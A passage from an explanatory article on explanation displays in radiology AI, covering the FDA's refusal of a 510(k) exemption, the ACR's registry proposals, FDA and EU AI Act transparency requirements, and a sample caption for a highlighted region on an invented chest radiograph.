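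In April 2026, the FDA refused to exempt these kinds of software from 510(k) review, as Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*. The company Harrison.ai had petitioned for the exemption, arguing that radiologists readily detect changes that affect safety by looking at the images or through routine testing. The FDA disagreed, because the patient's true condition may not be known before a wrong output leads to a misdiagnosis. On a screening mammogram, for instance, a doctor often cannot tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy, and a doctor who looks at a minimal region has the same problem.

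The FDA also cited the limitations of monitoring products after sale when it refused the exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. The American College of Radiology's *ACR Comments FDA CAD Petition* (2026) describes the 510(k) summaries as the main public source on how these products perform. The College, which represents US radiologists, asked the FDA to require public summaries of post-market results and participation in an independent national registry if it granted the exemption. The College already runs its own registry, Assess-AI.

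A registry can reveal that a product's accuracy is falling at some hospitals, but it can reveal misuse of a highlighted area only if it also records what doctors thought the area meant. Incident reports can reveal such misuse only if someone notices that the display contributed to a mistake. Surveys and audits could be used to find out directly whether doctors use highlighted areas to locate disease, estimate its size or decide where to stop looking. None of the products described here displays a minimal region, so even a complete record of their use could not show how doctors would treat one.

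### US guidance and the EU AI Act

Neither the FDA's transparency guidance nor the EU AI Act requires minimal regions or any other particular method of explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* sets out most of the requirements and the dates, which were as follows in late 2026:

| Text | What it covers | Status for medical imaging AI |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency principles of the FDA, Health Canada and the UK regulator | intended use, performance, limitations, data, monitoring and, where appropriate, how the algorithm works | published June 2024; not binding |
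| EU AI Act, Article 13 | output that users can interpret, with instructions on the system's performance and limits | applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | human oversight, including awareness of automation bias | applies from 2 August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | a person's right to an explanation of certain decisions | does not apply to medical devices |

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and classifies many AI medical devices as high-risk. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028. Meanwhile, the EU's data protection law does not create a general right to a technical explanation of every AI-assisted medical decision.

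Article 13 requires that users be able to interpret a system's output correctly, so a minimal region could help a manufacturer comply, but a misleading one could make compliance harder. There is no agreed standard for judging the quality of an explanation. The review cites a survey of radiology studies which found that, of the 179 studies that included explanations of an AI system, only one formally measured their quality. Two vendors could therefore both advertise explainable products without giving a hospital any way to compare the explanations.

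### What a responsible display would state

In the invented radiograph, the drain and the pleural line are each enough for the label with a black fill, but the line is no longer enough with a fill that subtracts a point. Suppose that the second fill is grey and that the software outlines the drain. A responsible caption could read:

> The software still labels the image "pneumothorax" when black replaces everything outside the outlined area. It also gives this label when shown only a second area, along the edge of the lung, on a black background, but not on a grey one. The outline is only for examining how the software reached its label. We have not tested the outline for finding a pneumothorax or judging its size. Areas outside the outline may contain disease.

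The caption lists both fills and the second area so that the doctor does not judge the classifier by one region alone. If the search stopped after finding one region, the caption should include a warning that others may exist. A caption for a necessary region would need different wording.

Existing products offer some useful examples. ChestView lists the findings it covers on every result, and when it finds nothing it displays "NO CHESTVIEW ROI" (region of interest) instead of labeling the radiograph normal. BriefCase-Triage puts its restriction on the preview itself, where a doctor is more likely to see it than in a manual.

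A caption may still fail, as the confusion over stroke software suggests. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* also warns that the position of an explanation on the screen and the opacity of an overlay can change how clinicians respond. The manufacturer should therefore test the complete display by having doctors view it and then outline the disease. If their outlines shrink towards the region, the caption has not worked.
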